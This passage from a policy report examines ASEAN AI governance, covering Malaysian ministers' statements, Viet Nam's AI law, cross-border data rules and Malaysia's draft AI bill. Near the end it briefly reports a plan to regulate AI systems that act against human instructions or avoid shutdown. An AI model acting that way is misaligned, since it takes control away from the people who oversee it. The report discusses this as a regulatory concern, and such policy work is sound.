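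The agreement lets willing countries start a project and others join later. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, said this meant ASEAN would not have to move at the pace of its slowest member. For example, he said, a few countries could open up data flows in one industry, with safeguards for privacy and national security.

As chair, the Philippines also had its own AI project for small businesses. In July, Kao said that ASEAN was preparing a leaders' declaration and an action plan on AI for micro, small and medium-sized firms, which it aimed to adopt at the November summit. Singapore takes over the chair in 2027. Josephine Teo, its digital minister, has promised to build on the Philippines' work with small firms (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). She also wants to align the region's approaches to AI governance (Goh,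 2026, *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair*).

### Are national rules converging?

The evidence of convergence is strongest for voluntary principles. Brunei drew on the ASEAN Guide for its own national guide to AI governance and ethics. Malaysia's principles are also close to ASEAN's, though they predate them. In Hanoi, Chinh urged ASEAN to implement the Guide effectively.

Binding AI rules vary much more across ASEAN. Viet Nam passed a general AI law in December 2025 that took effect in March 2026. It sorts AI systems by risk and requires high-risk ones to undergo conformity assessments, which check them against legal requirements. Singapore has no general AI law and relies on voluntary frameworks and narrower laws on particular harms. Malaysia is in between, with its AI Governance Bill still to come.

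Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants in all three countries. If the software counts as high-risk in Viet Nam, the company must complete an assessment there. In Singapore it can follow voluntary guidance, as long as it obeys existing laws, such as those on personal data. In Malaysia it can do much the same for now, but it may have to prepare another set of documents once the bill passes.

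Binding rules on personal data are more common. Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Viet Nam all have general data protection laws, which apply to AI when a system uses personal data. These laws also differ in what they require. If an online shop sends 10,000 customer conversations from Hanoi to Singapore to train a chatbot, it generally has to file an impact assessment with the Vietnamese authorities. If it sends similar data from Singapore to Hanoi, it can usually rely on a contract that guarantees comparable protection, without filing an assessment. ASEAN's model contract clauses make the contract easier to write, but they don't remove the filing requirement in Viet Nam.

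These differences have prompted warnings about fragmentation. ERIA, a research institute that advises the region's governments, found in its policy brief *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future* that only six members had explicit AI strategies. Before DEFA was signed, ERIA hoped that the agreement's AI commitments would bring members closer together. A duty to cooperate would only partly achieve this.

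Members have not agreed on a common approach to the great powers either. In September 2026, ASEAN had no position on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that China had proposed, or on Pax Silica, a US-led AI coalition, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). If members join different groups, they could end up with different technical standards as well as different laws.

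The digital ministers want both more closely aligned rules and room for national choice. Their Hanoi declaration called for policy harmonisation led by the working group, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Hanoi Digital Declaration (6th ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting) including Artificial Intelligence commitments*. Their joint statement from the same meeting noted recommendations from an industry dialogue that offered "adaptable guidance rather than prescriptive frameworks". Each member could choose what suited its priorities and institutions.

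There is a good case for that flexibility, because members have unequal AI capacity, as Ngo pointed out, and Laos and Timor-Leste can learn from Viet Nam's experience before writing their own laws. But convergence could get harder with time. Once a country has a law, its regulators train staff and its companies pay to comply, so changing the law to match a neighbour's is expensive.

A sensible compromise would be to agree early on the parts that are easiest to share, such as definitions and test methods, and leave penalties and enforcement to each country. Malaysia could do this now because its bill has not reached parliament. If the Ministry of Digital adopted the OECD's terms for AI incidents, as the Expanded Guide suggests, Malaysia would give up very little control over its own law. A Thai regulator could then read a Malaysian report about the pharmacy chatbot and know whether any children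 had been hurt.

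## Chang's statements on regional AI cooperation, 2025 to 2026

While Gobind promoted the ASEAN AI Safety Network, Chang spent Malaysia's year as ASEAN chair talking mainly about start-ups, research and skills. English- and Chinese-language coverage contains no direct call from him for interoperable AI rules or a shared ASEAN ethics framework for AI, though he may have made one in Malay or in parliament. His ministry came closest in a November 2025 statement, which committed Malaysia to "policy coordination" with other ASEAN members but did not specify which policies.

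| Date | Occasion | Main subject | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Press interview | Start-ups | Chang's words, edited |
| 3 May 2025 | Entrepreneurs' summit, Ipoh | AI law in Malaysia | Quotations and paraphrase |
| September 2025 | ASEAN Bioethics Seminar, Kota Kinabalu | Biotechnology ethics | One quotation; paraphrase on ASEAN |
| 25–27 November 2025 | Autumn Economic Forum, Ho Chi Minh City | AI, young people and regional innovation | Chang's Facebook post; separate ministry statement |
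| Early 2026 | Press interview | Bringing research to market | Chang's words |
| 26 June 2026 | Science ministers' meeting, Vientiane | Research cooperation | Chang's Facebook post, partly paraphrased |
| 18 August 2026 | Technologists' conference, Kuala Lumpur | Skills and data centres | Quotation and paraphrase |

### Start-ups and the chairmanship

In a March 2025 interview with the technology news site TNGlobal, Chang said MOSTI's role in the chairmanship would be to lead ASEAN's start-up initiatives. The main project was Startup ASEAN, a regional online directory of start-ups and investors that Cradle Fund, a MOSTI agency, had launched in December 2024. All ten countries then in ASEAN had people on its task force. Malaysia was also discussing joint competitions and training programmes for start-ups with South Korea, China and India.

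In the edited excerpts, Chang mentioned AI only as one of several industries that might invest in a new economic zone shared with Singapore. The only law whose enforcement he discussed was the Malaysian Space Board Act, which regulates space activities. He may have said more about AI than the excerpts include, but start-ups were clearly his priority for the year.

That priority gives him a practical reason to care about AI rules. A Malaysian start-up could find a hospital in Hanoi through the directory, but if its diagnostic software counted as high-risk, the start-up would now have to complete Viet Nam's conformity assessment before selling it. A large company can afford separate assessments in several countries more easily than a firm with eight employees can. Chang said he wanted "startup-friendly policies" across ASEAN, and interoperable AI rules would be a good example, though he did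 not make that connection in the interview.

### The May 2025 remarks on AI law

Chang told reporters in Ipoh on 3 May 2025 that the government had no clear timeline for AI laws, but that the "ultimate goal" was for the national guidelines to "eventually be enforced as law", according to The Vibes' *AI Governance Guidelines set as interim regulatory reference* (2025).

In September 2024 Chang had hoped that parliament would enact parts of the guidelines. Now he seemed to mean all of them, but he was speaking to reporters after an event, and the text could hardly become law as written because MOSTI had not settled the definitions of its principles. A court cannot fine a company for a lack of "inclusiveness" unless the law explains what inclusiveness requires. Chang probably meant that a law would draw on the guidelines' ideas.

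In the meantime, he said, prosecutors could use the Communications and Multimedia Act and the Penal Code. The Vibes linked his remarks to growing concern about AI scams. If a fraudster cloned a woman's voice from a video and phoned her father to ask for money, prosecutors could charge the fraudster without an AI law, because the Penal Code already makes cheating a crime. They would find it harder to act against the company whose software copied her voice without checking that she had agreed.

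Chang also said that MOSTI had consulted the relevant companies and that they had agreed to follow the guidelines. Their agreement offers some reassurance about established firms, although The Vibes gives no figures on compliance. It does not address fraudsters or foreign software companies that took no part in the consultation.

### Ethics guidelines for biotechnology

In September 2025 Chang encouraged other ASEAN countries to adopt ethical standards similar to Malaysia's, but for biotechnology rather than AI. He was launching Malaysia's first National Biotechnology Ethics Guidelines at an ASEAN seminar in Kota Kinabalu. Their 15 principles include human dignity and respect for autonomy, and the guidelines deal with genetic data, clinical research and the treatment of animals. The Sun quotes Chang as saying that they would help innovation progress "responsibly while maintaining public trust",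 but only paraphrases his hope that other members would adopt similar standards.

MOSTI took much the same approach to biotechnology as to AI, writing a set of principles for policymakers, researchers and industry and promising to review them regularly. The two subjects also overlap, and AI was among the topics at the seminar. If a laboratory uses AI to predict disease from patients' DNA, the biotechnology guidelines cover the genetic data and the AI guidelines cover the model. Similar biotechnology standards in Thailand would therefore also bring the two countries a little closer on medical AI.

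Chang was more ambitious about biotechnology than about AI, probably because Malaysia chaired ASEAN's Sub-Committee on Biotechnology, while Singapore holds the equivalent post for AI governance. The sub-committee belongs to the science ministers' side of ASEAN, and Malaysia planned to use the post to develop a common regional vision. Chang evidently does not object in principle to shared ethical standards in ASEAN, but the evidence that he wants them for AI is much weaker.

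### The Ho Chi Minh City forum

On 25 November 2025, Chang gave a talk to young people called "AI for Regional Innovation and Connectivity" at Viet Nam's Autumn Economic Forum. One of two accounts of what he said about AI at the forum is his own Facebook post from the next day, which Bernama's *Malaysia Pushes Youth Readiness For AI Era* (2025) quotes. He wrote that more than half of ASEAN's population is under 35 and that, with rising technical expertise, the region could become an "interconnected and globally competitive innovation hub". He listed ethical and responsible AI governance as part of Malaysia's approach, alongside training and work experience. He did not propose any common rules in the post.

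The other account, a MOSTI statement of 27 November, put more weight on policy. The ministry affirmed Malaysia's commitment to work with ASEAN members on policy coordination and a stronger regional digital ecosystem, and said that Chang had conveyed this position during the visit, as reported in Bernama's *Malaysia Affirms Commitment To Strengthen Regional Cooperation, Enhance Digital Ecosystem* (2025). This is the ministry's summary and does not quote Chang on this point. He discussed governance and ethical AI adoption in a keynote speech on digital transformation, so AI may be among the policies MOSTI had in mind, but it could also have meant data infrastructure or support for start-ups.

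Chang met Viet Nam's prime minister, Pham Minh Chinh, during the same visit. MOSTI's list of topics, which may be incomplete, includes cooperation in science and technology, food security, halal certification and a joint database. It does not include the AI law that Viet Nam was about to pass, although the law would have been an obvious subject for a minister who wanted interoperable rules.

### Chang's statements in 2026

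Chang gave TNGlobal another interview in early 2026. He reported that more than 10,000 start-ups had joined regional platforms, and said he wanted Malaysia to be a "trusted regional innovation hub" in AI, biotechnology and other fields. He also wanted it to be a "regional STI connector" (science, technology and innovation) that helps Malaysian innovators find partners, customers and investors abroad. He mentioned regulation only once, promising "regulatory support" for getting research into use. He thought the technology industry's success would depend partly on public trust, but proposed no rules to build that trust.

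On 26 June he attended the science ministers' meeting in Vientiane, where Malaysia argued for a more integrated ASEAN research system to tackle problems such as food security and climate change. According to Bernama's *ASEAN Needs To Move Towards More Integrated STI Ecosystem* (2026), he also met separately with his counterparts from Singapore, Brunei and Thailand to discuss possible collaboration on AI, semiconductors, biotechnology, space and nuclear technology.

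This kind of research could eventually make rules more interoperable. Malaysia, Brunei and Singapore all have Malay as an official language. If their researchers built a shared set of safety tests for chatbots in Malay, each country's regulator could more easily accept the others' results. Chang has not publicly proposed such a project.

His August speech to technologists was mostly about Malaysia. He pointed to more than 140 billion ringgit (about 34.5 billion US dollars) of data centre and cloud investments approved between 2021 and 2025, and called for innovation based on trust and collaboration. Xinhua quotes, without explaining it, his phrase "agile governance", which usually refers to rules that officials can revise quickly. The public consultation on Malaysia's AI bill had closed less than three weeks earlier, but Xinhua reports no comment from him on the bill.

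Chang may soon have more influence over the regional agenda, because Malaysia will chair the science ministers' meeting in 2027. As chair, Malaysia could propose a deadline for the data governance standards that the ministers promised in 2024, but more work on start-ups seems more likely. When Kao met Chang in Vientiane, he praised Malaysia's 2025 start-up events and welcomed its preparations to chair the meeting, according to ASEAN.

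### Gobind's calls for common standards

Gobind has spoken much more directly than Chang about regional rules. In June 2025 he represented Malaysia at UNESCO's forum on AI ethics in Bangkok and encouraged regional partnerships on responsible AI governance (Bernama, *Malaysia Strengthens ASEAN Collaboration On Digital Tech And AI*, 2025). At the Kuala Lumpur AI summit that August, he called for a regional approach "grounded in common principles, mutual trust, and shared ambition".

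He also discussed interoperable frameworks there. GovInsider paraphrased him as saying that governments would have to discuss each country's needs to find common ground. He called setting standards "a process that is alive", because new technologies will keep requiring new standards. Cambodia's minister, Chea Vandeth, referred to interoperability more directly, saying that good data governance would open the way to "interoperable governance of AI". ERIA made the firmest case for common AI standards, in connection with a ministerial roundtable that Gobind chaired during the summit.

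In February 2026 Gobind proposed a "modular" regional framework at an AI summit in New Delhi. He said a single approach was not feasible because ASEAN's members were at different stages of development. He said they should agree on the final goals but start from different points and move at different speeds, according to Twentytwo13's *Gobind* (2026).

He did not say what the modules would be. If there were modules for incident reporting, testing and liability, Laos might begin with incident reporting while Singapore adopted all three. Officials in Singapore could then understand a Lao incident report straight away, and Laos could add the testing module once it had enough specialists. This would work well if countries used the same version of each module they adopted. If each government rewrote the modules to suit itself, companies would face much the same differences as before.

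Indonesia has been blunter than either Malaysian minister. In June 2026, it urged ASEAN members to develop a common framework for AI governance (Astro Awani, *Indonesia gesa ASEAN bangunkan rangka kerja tadbir urus AI bersama*, 2026).

Chang and Gobind both want responsible AI to support economic growth, and both value the national guidelines, which Chang's ministry wrote and Gobind promoted in New Delhi. They differ mainly in what they ask of ASEAN. Chang mostly wants people, companies and research to move more easily between countries, while Gobind also wants governments to agree on how to govern AI. This difference closely matches their jobs, so it is poor evidence that they disagree.

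Chang and Gobind differed more clearly on the timing of legislation. Chang had no timeline in May 2025, but by 24 November Gobind was saying that a draft AI bill was nearly complete.

### What became of Malaysia's AI legislation

Gobind's schedule has slipped since then. He planned to take the legislation to cabinet in June 2026, according to AMCHAM Malaysia's *Malaysia to Introduce Comprehensive Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Malay Mail's *Digital minister confirms AI governance bill to combat deepfakes* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Ministry of Digital still expected to bring the bill to parliament that year. The public consultation did not open until July. By October the expected date was early 2027, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026).

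The consultation paper proposes a central AI authority and five principles: human dignity, transparency and explainability, accountability, safety and security, and data governance. Developers and deployers would have to give these principles "due regard". The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026) describes the change as a move from voluntary guidelines to legally enforceable accountability.

Most of MOSTI's seven principles have a clear counterpart among the five. The main exceptions are fairness and inclusiveness, which are no longer separate principles. In Baker McKenzie's summary, fairness falls under data governance and depends on data quality.

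Under the proposal, if a bank buys a credit model from a software firm, the firm is the developer and the bank is the deployer, and each is accountable according to its control over the system. The national guidelines left this question open. A bank that retrains the model on its own customers' records would probably be both developer and deployer.

A family wrongly refused a home loan because of the model might still get little help. The four kinds of harm listed in the paper are death, bodily injury, unlawful loss of fundamental liberty and a breach of written law. Losing a house is none of these unless the refusal broke an existing law, so the credit model could be placed in the low-risk tier. Under the ASEAN Guide's method, the harm would be rated severe. The bill's principle of human dignity would offer some protection, since it forbids putting important decisions entirely beyond human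 review. The ministry could do more by adding serious financial loss to the list before the bill reaches parliament.

The paper treats near misses as possible incidents, so the pharmacy chain might have to report its chatbot's wrong doses in Penang even though no child was hurt there. This is sensible because regulators would learn of the fault early. But the OECD would class the event as a hazard, so Malaysia could avoid confusion by requiring reports of both hazards and incidents and labelling them separately.

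Gobind's plans also go beyond the guidelines. In October he said the bill would deal with AI systems that act against human instructions or avoid being shut down, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*. The Expanded Guide had left that subject for later. In November Gobind told parliament that the government was preparing crisis protocols and mandatory responses for high-risk uses, including AI companions that children might become emotionally dependent on. Xinhua reported that the Health Ministry would help with mental health and the ministry for women and families would help with social protection.

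The record so far partly supports Chang's approach of issuing guidelines first. The guidelines gave companies a common reference in September 2024, at least two years before they could have had a law, and many of the ideas in them are still in the bill. He was also right that legislation would take time. But the guidelines themselves are not becoming law, although he had hoped in Ipoh that they would. Another ministry has written a new set of principles, which parliament has yet to vote on.

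The bill's effect on ASEAN coordination will depend on details the ministry has yet to settle. The proposed authority would take part in international technical cooperation, but Baker McKenzie describes no procedure for accepting another country's assessments. Without such a procedure, Malaysian start-ups could pass an assessment in Viet Nam and still have to repeat much of the work at home.
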